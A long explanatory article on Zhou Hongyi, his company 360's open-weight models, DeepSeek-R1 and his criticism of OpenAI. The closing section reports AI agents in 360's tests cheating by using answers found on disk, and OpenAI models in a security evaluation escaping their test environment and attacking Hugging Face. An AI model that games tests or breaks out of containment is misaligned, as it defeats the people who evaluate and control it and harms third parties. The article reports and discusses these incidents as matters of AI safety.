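# Zhou Hongyi on open-source AI models, DeepSeek and OpenAI

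## Zhou Hongyi, 360 and open models before DeepSeek

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎, born 1970) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who co-founded the security company 360 and is its chairman and chief executive. He is a prominent advocate of open AI models, which anyone can download and run. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Zhou says he had predicted that open models would catch up with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, and that R1's success proved him right. Whether it did depends on what he means by "open" and on what he had said before R1 was released.

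Zhou took a master's degree at Xi'an Jiaotong University and in 1998 founded 3721, a search service that sold Chinese-language keywords that stood in for web addresses in Roman letters. Yahoo bought it in 2004 for $120 million and made him head of Yahoo China. He fell out with Yahoo's management, left, and in 2005 started Qihoo 360 with Qi Xiangdong. The company became known for giving away antivirus software, and it also runs a browser and a search engine. Its largest source of revenue is advertising. According to *三六零的业绩持续“稳定”* (2024), a newspaper report on the company's accounts, revenue fell to 9.06 billion yuan in 2023, the lowest since 360 listed in Shanghai in 2018, and the net loss was 492 million yuan. The newer large-model and security businesses had added little.

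Its current AI business follows a similar pattern. According to 澎湃新闻's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026), 360 has built what Zhou calls a "sovereign AI" operating system, which some government bodies and companies already use. The system allocates computing power, holds the organisation's knowledge base, provides tools for building AI agents and controls what those agents may do. Zhou argues that maturing open models let a company run AI on its own servers without training a model from scratch. 360 sells the software around the model, so better and cheaper open models help its sales.

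Zhou is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body that meets every March alongside China's legislature. Members submit proposals but do not vote on laws. The seat gives Zhou standing and a yearly audience for his views on AI, but it does not make those views government policy. In late 2024 he also became a chair of the World Internet Conference's first committee on AI. He was the only chair from business, according to *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (任 and 杨, 2024).

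360 was already under US restrictions when Zhou, its head, criticised American bans on DeepSeek. In May 2020 the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, which stops American firms from exporting technology to listed companies without a licence. In October 2022 the Defense Department added it to a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States.

### What "open source" covers

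A company that has trained a large language model can publish some or all of its parts. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. The developer can also publish the code that runs the model, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and the data itself. Many developers also write a technical report describing the method and test results. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer publishes nothing else. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, keeps the weights private and sells access.

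The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release much more than a model's weights. According to a Chinese policy brief, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI 普惠化平权化发展* (2025), the purpose is to let others reproduce the model. The developer must explain where the data came from, how to obtain it and how it was processed, but need not release the data itself. The definition also requires that anyone be allowed to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

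| Part | What the OSI definition requires | What DeepSeek supplied with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, free to use, change and share | Yes, under the permissive MIT licence |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes, through the code for its base model, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Code for training and data processing | Yes | No |
| Training data | A full account of sources and processing | A general description; the data stayed private |
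| Technical report | Not as such | Yes |

So R1 is an open-weight model, but it is not open source by the OSI's standard. This affected 360's own researchers. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) called DeepSeek's training data proprietary and gave this as their reason for developing an alternative with public data.

DeepSeek began as partly open and gradually released its remaining code, according to *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal article. In October 2026, 澎湃新闻 reported that DeepSeek had announced it was open-sourcing DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run models efficiently. Such code makes a model cheaper to run but does little to help anyone retrace how it was trained.

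Zhou uses "open source" (开源) loosely to mean open weights with a technical report. That is mostly enough for the business uses he has in mind, because a company can run a model on its own servers, or adapt it, without seeing the training data.

### 360's own models before R1

360 did not start with open models. Its first large model, 360 Zhinao ("Smart Brain"), entered public testing in 2023 as an online service. Li noted in *360 releases Smart Brain* that individual users had to apply for access. When testing began, Zhou withdrew his earlier estimate that ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models.

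An item dated 28 March 2024 in DoNews' *周鸿祎*, the news site's index of headlines about Zhou, reports his plan to open a 7-billion-parameter Zhinao model so that all Chinese models could handle texts of more than 200,000 characters. On 12 April, 360 (2024) released a base model, trained on 3.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of mostly Chinese, English and code, and three chat versions with different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The largest window was 360,000 tokens, or about 500,000 Chinese characters, which the company called the longest of any open Chinese model at the time. *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) followed in May.

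It was a respectable small model. The base version averaged 56.15 on 360's own table of eleven benchmarks, third among the 15 models compared, behind ChatGLM3-6B at 58.67 and InternLM2-7B at 58.01. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model of that period averaged 39.8. The licence terms were stricter than those DeepSeek later chose for R1. 360 released the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who wanted to use the weights commercially had to apply by email, a condition that the OSI definition does not allow.

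360 released more models in 2024. The log in 奇虎360's *360Zhinao3* (2025) lists two models for search and a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that 360 had modified to accept 360,000 tokens. On 18 November, the company open-sourced a second 7-billion-parameter series, trained on about three times as much text as the first (360, 2024).

360 developed small open models, but it also used models that other firms had paid to train. Before R1 appeared, the company was accused of merely "wrapping" models from Zhipu AI and other developers. In TMTPost's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*, Zhou replied that wrapping can be shallow, such as calling a model through its programming interface, or deep, such as building it into an office suite. He saw neither as inferior.

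### The ten predictions

In a lecture at Tsinghua University on 25 February 2025, Zhou restated ten predictions about AI that he said he had made before R1. 古 (2025), in *周鸿祎受邀到清华授课 解读DeepSeek如何重塑全球AI格局*, reported them roughly as follows:

- Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the traditional route is slowing.
- "Slow thinking", or step-by-step reasoning, is the new direction.
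- Models are becoming more specialised, smaller and cheaper.
- The quality and density of knowledge determine what a model can do.
- Handling images and sound as well as text matters more and more.
- Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, will speed up the adoption of models.
- Open models catch up with closed ones.
- The gap between China and the United States is narrowing fast.

The list has ten items if "more specialised", "smaller" and "cheaper" count separately. 古 gives no date or occasion for the list's first appearance. The date matters because Zhou later presented R1 as proof that he had been right.

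One candidate is a list of ten trends for 2024 that Zhou announced early that January. DoNews summarises it as a forecast that "killer" applications would arrive and that the hard part would shift from the model itself to training one to fit a particular business. The two lists may share items, but the summary does not mention open models, so it does not show that Zhou was already predicting parity between open and closed models.

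In November 2024, around the time he advised against following OpenAI, Zhou told 任 and 杨 that China faced limits on chips and data and should build specialised models. In December he said on a conference panel that AGI would not arrive so quickly, according to the transcript in Sun (2024), *T-EDGE Conference Panel Calls for Use of AI to Address Issues*.

The closest match came on 12 January 2025, eight days before R1, when Zhou spoke to alumni of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to 中国网's *周鸿祎西安交大校友会演讲* (2025), he named six trends that cover most of the later list: the narrowing gap with foreign AI, slow thinking, small specialised models, knowledge quality, multimodal models and agents. He also mentioned open models, saying that they and falling access prices had lowered the barrier to using AI. This is a claim about cost, and a model can be cheap and free to download but still perform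 much worse than the best closed one.

Much of the list predates R1, but the item that matters most for Zhou's case has no known dated source before the Tsinghua lecture, five weeks after R1 came out. He may well have said it earlier, in a talk that nobody reported in full, but the only evidence that he did is his own word.

Even if Zhou's forecast could be firmly dated to early January 2025, he would deserve limited credit for it, because the trend was already visible in released models. The same forecast in January 2024 would be more impressive. OpenAI had shown what step-by-step reasoning could do with o1 in September 2024. In December, DeepSeek released V3, the open-weight base model for R1, with benchmark scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

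Zhou's wording also grew stronger over time. In a later restatement, reported by 环球网, he said openness had enabled Chinese AI to catch up with the United States technologically, and gave DeepSeek as the example. On the same occasion, he promoted 360's models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which he said kept more than 70% of the ability of conventional models at 1% to 10% of the size.

### 360's models after R1

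Once R1's weights were public, 360 built on them. Along with R1, DeepSeek had released several smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. One was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. For *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025), the developers trained three copies of that model on answers R1 had generated, one each for mathematics, coding and science, and then merged them. They reported that the merged model nearly matched the full R1 in mathematics at about a twentieth of the size.

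Light-R1, from March 2025, is better documented. Wen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not been trained in long reasoning. They collected about a million mathematics questions, kept those with known answers, and removed any that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. They then had a small model attempt each question and dropped the ones it solved easily. DeepSeek-R1 answered the remaining 76,000 or so, and the team used its correct solutions as training examples.

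The team trained the model on a curriculum of increasing difficulty, starting with the large set and then moving to about 3,000 of the most difficult questions. In a third stage, called preference optimisation, they paired R1's correct solutions with wrong ones from their own model and trained it to favour the correct ones. Finally, they merged several versions of the resulting model.

The main test was the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. On the 2024 questions, the starting model scored 16.6%. The first stage of training raised this to 69.0%, the second to 73.0%, and the finished Light-R1-32B reached 76.6%. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%, a difference of about one question. On the 2025 questions, Light-R1-32B scored 64.6% and DeepSeek's model 54.9%, a difference of about three questions. The focus on mathematics somewhat reduced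 the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 64.3% after the first stage to 61.8% at the end.

Wen and colleagues put the cost of this training at about $1,000 and described the model as trained "from scratch", which here means from a model without long reasoning. The $1,000 excludes what Alibaba spent on Qwen and what DeepSeek spent on R1, whose solutions were needed to create the training set.

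The 3,000 hard questions were useful on their own. When the team trained DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on them, its scores on the two AIME years rose to 78.1% and 65.9%. A 14-billion-parameter version had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It scored 74.0% and 60.2%, and reinforcement learning added less than two points to each score. These were strong results for small models in March 2025, but newer models have long since passed them.

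360 released Light-R1's weights, training data and code, which is more than DeepSeek released for R1. Alibaba, however, has not published the training data for Qwen, the model 360 built on, so outsiders can reproduce 360's training but not Qwen's.

In April 2025 Qihoo 360 (奇虎360) released a third series of 7-billion-parameter Zhinao models as open models, this time free for commercial use. The series included a long-reasoning version. Later releases on the company's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, are mostly specialised tools and datasets, including an image generator, a model that transfers make-up between photographs and a Chinese-language text model.

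## Why Zhou expects open models to win, and how he used DeepSeek as proof

When 360 built small reasoning models on R1, it did what Zhou expects companies everywhere to do with a good free model. He explained why at Tsinghua on 25 February 2025, to about 3,000 people in the hall and online, and again in March at the annual session of the CPPCC. Put together, his argument runs like this:

1. A strong model that costs nothing attracts developers, who build applications on it.
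2. Engineers, professors and doctoral students around the world help to improve the technology, which repays the developer even if it earns little directly.
3. Governments, companies and cloud providers adopt the model without any sales effort.
4. So much comes to depend on the model that it turns into a "root technology" (根技术) for the whole industry.
5. Other developers move to the open camp too.

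Zhou said in March that "open-source will triumph over closed-source systems," according to Profit's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation, Says Zhou Hongyi*. 古 reported that at Tsinghua, he also credited DeepSeek with ending China's "war of a hundred models", in which many companies spent heavily on training their own base models.

The claim that outsiders improve the model is the weakest part of the argument. It is based on open-source software, where a programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the fix to the maintainers, and every user gets it in the next version. But a company that trains R1's weights further creates its own new model and leaves DeepSeek's unchanged. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports a related objection from Robin Li, the founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, who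 argued in April 2024 that users cannot follow changes in a model's parameters as they can with Linux or Android. Outsiders' contributions to DeepSeek can be mostly knowledge, such as published methods and better software for running models.

The "root technology" claim has more support, though more for DeepSeek's methods than for its weights. Tiezhen Wang, who helped Asian laboratories publish models on Hugging Face until May 2026, told Lo (2026) in *OpenAI or Deepseek?* that DeepSeek's training algorithm was becoming the default at many American research labs. Some developers also built on the weights. Deep Cogito fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to make the model it released in November 2025, which Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) called the leading American open-weight model.

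### A hundred million users in seven days

Zhou's main evidence at Tsinghua was R1's popularity. He said DeepSeek had gained 100 million users in seven days over the Spring Festival holiday, faster than any earlier application, without spending money on advertising.

Other user counts from the time are lower than Zhou's, although they measure different things. *China's DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT's Base* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's app had 22.15 million daily users on 31 January, about 40% of ChatGPT's number. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025) counts the devices that used the app each month, with 18.9 million in January and more than 100 million in March. Neither source refutes Zhou's figure, because the holiday ran into February and a running total of everyone who has tried an app is larger than a daily count. Zhou's total may also include people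 outside China. But the report of his lecture gives no source for the figure, and it does not mean that 100 million people were using DeepSeek regularly.

It is also unclear how much of this had to do with openness, since most of these people used a free app and never worked with the weights directly. Zhou himself partly credited the experience of using R1, which needed less careful prompting and showed its reasoning, making people trust it. Li attributed the surge to technical ability and concluded that any start-up with a breakthrough can take its rivals' users, which should worry DeepSeek too.

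Adoption by other companies is better evidence, because they could run R1 themselves only if they had the weights. Profit listed Baidu, Tencent and China's three telecoms operators among the companies that had integrated open models by March 2025, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon abroad. Sources disagree about how much companies used R1 for real work. Hugging Face wrote that companies that had relied on closed models put R1 straight into production. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but they saw open models as serious competition for paid coding and agent work only from mid-2026.

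### Reinforcement learning and pre-training

For years, developers had improved their models by adding more text and computing power to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Zhou also told the Tsinghua audience that this approach had reached a bottleneck and that R1 had broken through it with reinforcement learning. He called R1 and GPT-4o different species. He was more specific in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster, published on 7 March in CGTN's *CPPCC member Zhou Hongyi talks DeepSeek, AI development* (2025). CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI research* quotes him describing the new direction as "reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning", which means without training the model to imitate example answers.

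That describes one of the two models in DeepSeek's paper. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained R1-Zero. They started from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base and gave it no example answers. At each step the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. Fixed rules checked the results, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The algorithm, GRPO, then scored each attempt against the others at the same question:

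advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

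R1, the model the public used, did have supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it performed poorly at tasks such as writing. So for R1 the team began with a few thousand example solutions, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 further examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The extra stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but they raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 53.6 to 92.3. Much of the user experience that Zhou praised therefore came from stages he didn't mention.

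His broader point, that progress was moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning, is partly right. Reinforcement learning produced a very large gain without a new base model, but it needed a good base model. DeepSeek had pre-trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues wrote that this text included a lot of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible attempts for the algorithm to select from. They also expected the method to work best where a program can check the answer. Writing needs a second model to judge quality, and the model in training may learn to exploit that second model's weaknesses.

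Zhou overstated one of R1's abilities. He praised it for combining live web search with reasoning, but according to Guo and colleagues, the model could not use search engines or other tools. The app around it did the searching. Zhou acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 had used reinforcement learning earlier, but he valued R1 because DeepSeek had published the method.

### Baidu's reversal

Baidu is the clearest example of a rival opening its models. In an internal speech in April 2024, Li said that open models were often small and had not proved themselves at scale. TechNode's *Open source models make little sense says Baidu CEO* (2024) quotes a memo that gives his economic argument for closed models, which is that they earn money and "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent".

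DeepSeek put pressure on that business a month later by releasing its open model V2 and charging one yuan per million tokens for access. Alibaba's cloud division responded by cutting some prices by up to 97%, and Baidu and Tencent followed, according to a Reuters report that DW (2025) carried. Baidu turned to openness later, after R1. On 14 February 2025 it announced that it would open its next Ernie model from 30 June, which RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025) called a major shift in strategy. Li told investors the following week that the decision came partly from DeepSeek's success, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move*.

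As promised, Baidu released ten variants of Ernie 4.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, The Decoder reported, and went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Eleven days after Baidu's announcement, Zhou told his Tsinghua audience that companies and developers around the world were moving to open models.

He was right about China. But a company gives up less by opening a model that isn't the best available, and The Decoder judged Ernie 4.5 to be strong but not the best. Hugging Face also pointed to pressures that Chinese developers shared, including scarce computing power and regulation. The leading American companies have reacted differently. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025, but both it and Anthropic have kept their best models closed.

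In July 2025 Zhou went further and said, incorrectly, that DeepSeek had been the first to make a large model free and open. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 later that year, and Cloutier and colleagues describe Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier. Zhou's own company, 360, had also released an open-weight model nine months before R1. A Shanghai newspaper report, Xinmin (2025), put Meta first too, but dismissed Llama as "Schrödinger's open source" because Meta kept the training code and data private and allowed only research use. The research-only condition applied to the first Llama, but Llama 2's licence allowed most commercial use. Xinmin also wrote that DeepSeek had published its training data, which it had not.

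A narrower version of Zhou's claim would be correct, because according to Hugging Face, R1 was the first Chinese open model to enter the mainstream global rankings.

### From free models to sovereign AI

By October 2026 Zhou was putting more weight on control. When DeepSeek announced that it would open DeepInfer, he called this a sign of technical confidence. DeepInfer runs a server's ordinary processors and graphics chips at the same time, so the server can handle more tasks. This matters to companies that want to run models on their own hardware.

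Zhou told 澎湃新闻 that many companies use "rented" AI, where someone else controls the model, computing power and platform. He compared this to building a business on a tap that another person controls. If the supplier raises its prices, the customer has to pay, and if it changes the service, the customer's work may stop. The danger grows once AI agents do a company's daily work, because they build up knowledge and experience that the supplier might end up owning. His remedy is "sovereign AI", in which the user controls the model, computing power and data.

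This is a better argument than the one about outside contributors, and it holds even if open models are not the best. A developer cannot raise the price of weights that a customer has already downloaded, or switch them off. But the customer still depends on others for chips, which Zhou names as China's bottleneck, and for better models. A customer that buys 360's sovereign AI system also depends on 360.

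The argument is also a sales pitch. Caijing's website carried almost the same text under a notice describing such items as company publicity. The text ended with an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that sovereignty requirements could affect 30–40% of the world's AI spending by 2030, a market of $500–600 billion.

### How close open models have come

Like Zhou, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, treated R1 as a turning point. Xinmin Weekly's *AI大模型之战* (2025) reported his comment that open models were surpassing closed ones, but nearly two years later they have not done so.

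In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. He took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | mid-2026 | 95 |
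| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

By this measure, Llama 3.1 had come closer to the frontier than R1 did six months later, which weakens the idea that open models caught up when R1 was released. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and was 93 days behind. Raschka noted that the true gap may be larger, since companies may have had better unreleased models.

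Whether the gap is closing depends on how it is measured. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The date has now passed and the gap is still open. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind and far cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, found a delay of six to seven months in cybersecurity, 360's own field.

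Cloutier and colleagues are more favourable to Zhou. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But in their account, a closed laboratory starts every era, and the others then work out what it did and copy it, partly through distillation, with volunteers playing little part. This explains why open models stay close but gives no reason to expect them to take the lead.

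Zhou has a stronger case on how much open models are used. Among models less than a year old, Hugging Face counted more downloads for Chinese models than for any other country's. The site mainly distributes open models, so its download counts don't measure whether people are leaving closed ones. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose figure is months older and leaves out ChatGPT. Closed models have still earned money as open ones have grown, and Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion.

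Zhou has described the gap more modestly since saying in May 2025 that China had caught up. In October 2026 he told TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's top tier, and led American ones in usage and market share. He still said open source would "absolutely" win. He expects more than half of all tokens to one day be used inside companies and homes, where owning a model matters most. For that market, a cheap model three months behind the best may be good enough.

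### Who pays for a free model

Li asked in 2024 how an open developer pays for computing power and talent, and there is still no general answer. Few companies have an owner like DeepSeek's. The company is a subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to Analyzify's *DeepSeek Statistics* (2025), and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that he did not care about the price war because his aim was AGI.

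Wang described some other ways to earn money. Running a large model takes skilled engineers, so many customers pay its developer to run it for them. Moonshot does good business this way with Kimi. A developer can also release a fine-tuned model and sell access to the base model. Open releases attract researchers, which saves on recruitment. But a cloud company can offer the same free model and keep all the profit. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has therefore changed its licence so that anyone who makes money from its model has to pay. Wang thought this fair. He also saw a real risk that laboratories would stop releasing models openly if they could not fund their research.

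Zhou says little about this problem, and 360 benefits from other companies' spending. He told TMTPost that 360 would stay out of the race to build base models and concentrate on agent platforms and security. At Tsinghua he recommended 360's Nano AI, which he said was better to use than DeepSeek's own app. Nano AI ran the full R1 with web search and offered more than 50 models from 16 Chinese developers. He also advised companies to build specialised models and connect them to knowledge bases and agents, and 360 sells the tools for that.

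Zhou's forecast could still be right, but if licences like MiniMax's became common, 360 would be among the companies that had to start paying.

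## Zhou's criticism of OpenAI and Sam Altman

Zhou argues for open models partly by criticising OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He criticised its strategy in 2024 and its secrecy in February 2025. By October 2026 he was questioning why American laboratories, including OpenAI, keep warning that their own AI is dangerous.

### Why follow OpenAI?

Zhou had already criticised OpenAI's strategy in a speech at Harvard on 13 April 2024. According to a repost on BestHub, he said that OpenAI's path was not the only one. He said the company believed in scaling, which means using more data, larger models and more computing power until superhuman intelligence appears.

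He turned this into advice for Chinese companies that November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Zheng (2024) reported in *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* that Zhou had been excited about general models a year earlier but now thought they could reach only the level of an undergraduate. He said training one took nearly all the public data on the internet, much of it poor. He recommended specialised models that a customer could run on one or two graphics cards, and said only giants such as Alibaba and Baidu needed to follow OpenAI's approach. His examples of specialised models were Google's AlphaGo for Go, AlphaFold for protein structures and AlphaChip for chip design.

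Two months later, DeepSeek's R1 contradicted part of Zhou's argument. DeepSeek was not one of the giants, and like OpenAI it built its reasoning model on a large general one. It used less computing power, which fits Zhou's doubts about scale, but a company that had followed his advice would not have built R1. General models also advanced beyond undergraduate level. In October 2026, Zhou told TMTPost that Anthropic's Mythos, a general model, was finding software vulnerabilities that people could not find.

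The advice has proved better for companies that only use AI. They could use R1, a strong general model, for free and spend their money on adapting it.

### o1 and R1

At Tsinghua in February 2025, Zhou acknowledged that o1 had used reinforcement learning first. But he said that o1 had fewer users because it cost money, and that OpenAI had published neither the model nor the technique. 古 reported that Zhou called R1 a milestone in the history of AI because it was free, public and widely used.

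Most of this comparison is fair. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, partly so that competitors could not train on them. R1 showed its steps, as a preview version had done in November 2024, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. Its licence allowed commercial use and let other developers train new models on its outputs. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* praised the accompanying paper for its close look at R1's training. DeepSeek also charged developers 2% to 4% of OpenAI's rates, according to Caixin's *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025).

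The comparison leaves out quality. *On DeepSeek's r1*, an assessment from early 2025, rated R1's answers slightly below o1's and further below those of o1 Pro, a more expensive version. It added that this gap mattered less than usual because reasoning models use a lot of computing power on every question, so a much cheaper one can be the better choice even if its answers are slightly worse.

Others had complained about OpenAI's secrecy before Zhou did. Fortune's *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name* (2023) described the mockery OpenAI received for withholding details of GPT-4. Zhou also treated private weights and an unpublished method as one fault, although a company can keep its weights private and still explain how it trained them. Other laboratories have used DeepSeek's methods more than its weights, so researchers probably lost more from OpenAI's unpublished method than from its private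 weights.

At a 2024 security conference, Zhou said that AI models should not be the exclusive moneymakers of a few companies, but he accepted that general models are costly and that developers may reasonably charge by the token, according to TMTPost.

### Altman's remark and gpt-oss

Zhou has mostly criticized OpenAI rather than Sam Altman, its chief executive. An exception is a February 2024 Weibo post about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which he called Altman a master of marketing who knew how to pace the company's releases. At the Harvard event in April 2024, Zhou dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that open models are inferior. His indirect target was Robin Li of Baidu, not Altman, as Caixin (2024) reported.

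Altman had conceded part of the argument before Zhou spoke at Tsinghua. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, he took questions on Reddit. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. Chua's *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy* reproduces the question and both qualifications. AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also called R1 a very good model and predicted that OpenAI would still build better ones, but with less of a lead than before.

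Chua, a software engineer, doubted that OpenAI could easily act on the remark. Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money elsewhere. OpenAI sells only AI, and its customers can switch to a rival at almost no cost.

Still, Altman announced on 31 March that an open model was coming. Industry insiders interviewed in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) said DeepSeek was only part of the reason. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks said an open model would let OpenAI serve customers it otherwise could not, such as a financial firm that must keep its data on its own systems or a manufacturer whose machines are not online. Zhou makes a similar argument for running models privately. Rao also expected OpenAI to hold something back so that the open model would not compete with its paid ones.

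The result was gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it came in two sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss 登場* (2025), the larger model nearly matched the company's o4-mini on several main benchmarks and needed a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, while the smaller performed about as well as o3-mini and could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both showed their full reasoning, which o1 had hidden. OpenAI trained them using techniques from its most advanced internal models, which stayed closed. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

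The blog Interconnected argued that R1 had paved the way for gpt-oss and noted that OpenAI had released gpt-oss in much the same way as R1. Zhou could reasonably claim this as a success for openness, but he is not known to have responded. After OpenAI changed its tone and backed a public letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, the chief executive of Moonshot, another Chinese developer, criticised the company, according to Digital Citizen's *Moonshot CEO Criticises OpenAI as Sam Altman Backs Open Weight AI Models*.

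### The "nuclear club"

In the interview TMTPost published on 14 October 2026, Zhou attributed American laboratories' frequent talk of danger to pressure from Chinese competitors. He said Chinese models had overtaken American ones in use because they were open. In his account, American companies responded by promoting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and then announced that AGI had arrived. This was easier to claim because they had defined AGI loosely, as AI that can outdo an ordinary person with the help of agents.

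Zhou suggested that frightening incidents had come to serve as proof of a model's ability. He joked that any company whose model had not escaped control or done some hacking would be too embarrassed to call it AGI. He named OpenAI and Anthropic, and said Google's incident looked more like one the company had arranged itself. He thought the security problems were real but that the companies had probably exaggerated them.

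He also saw a political purpose in the calls to slow down. He argued that strict rules would stop newcomers from catching up, and compared the leading laboratories to nuclear powers rushing to ban proliferation. He said the laboratories also hoped Washington would impose harsher sanctions on China to slow its open models. He acknowledged that Americans were divided, since President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had opposed the calls.

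Yet Zhou thinks the danger is real. He found it one-sided to dismiss AI safety as an American trick to mislead rivals, as some people in China do when they call it "Star Wars 2.0" after the missile defence programme of the 1980s. He said that loss of control is certain and the only question is how much harm it does. He attributes this to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching its goal. When the goal is strong enough, he argues, the moral training added afterwards stops working. In 360's own tests, agents that found the answers stored elsewhere on the disk used them to cheat.

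The record supports Zhou on the danger more than on the exaggeration. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI admitted that models in one of its security evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face did its own analysis of the attack, so the evidence does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. The admission would also make poor advertising, because it shows that OpenAI could not contain its own models. At the time, Zhou said the incident proved that AI safety was no longer a hypothetical problem, according to TechWeb's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI模型自主攻击Hugging Face事件真正可怕的地方* (2026).

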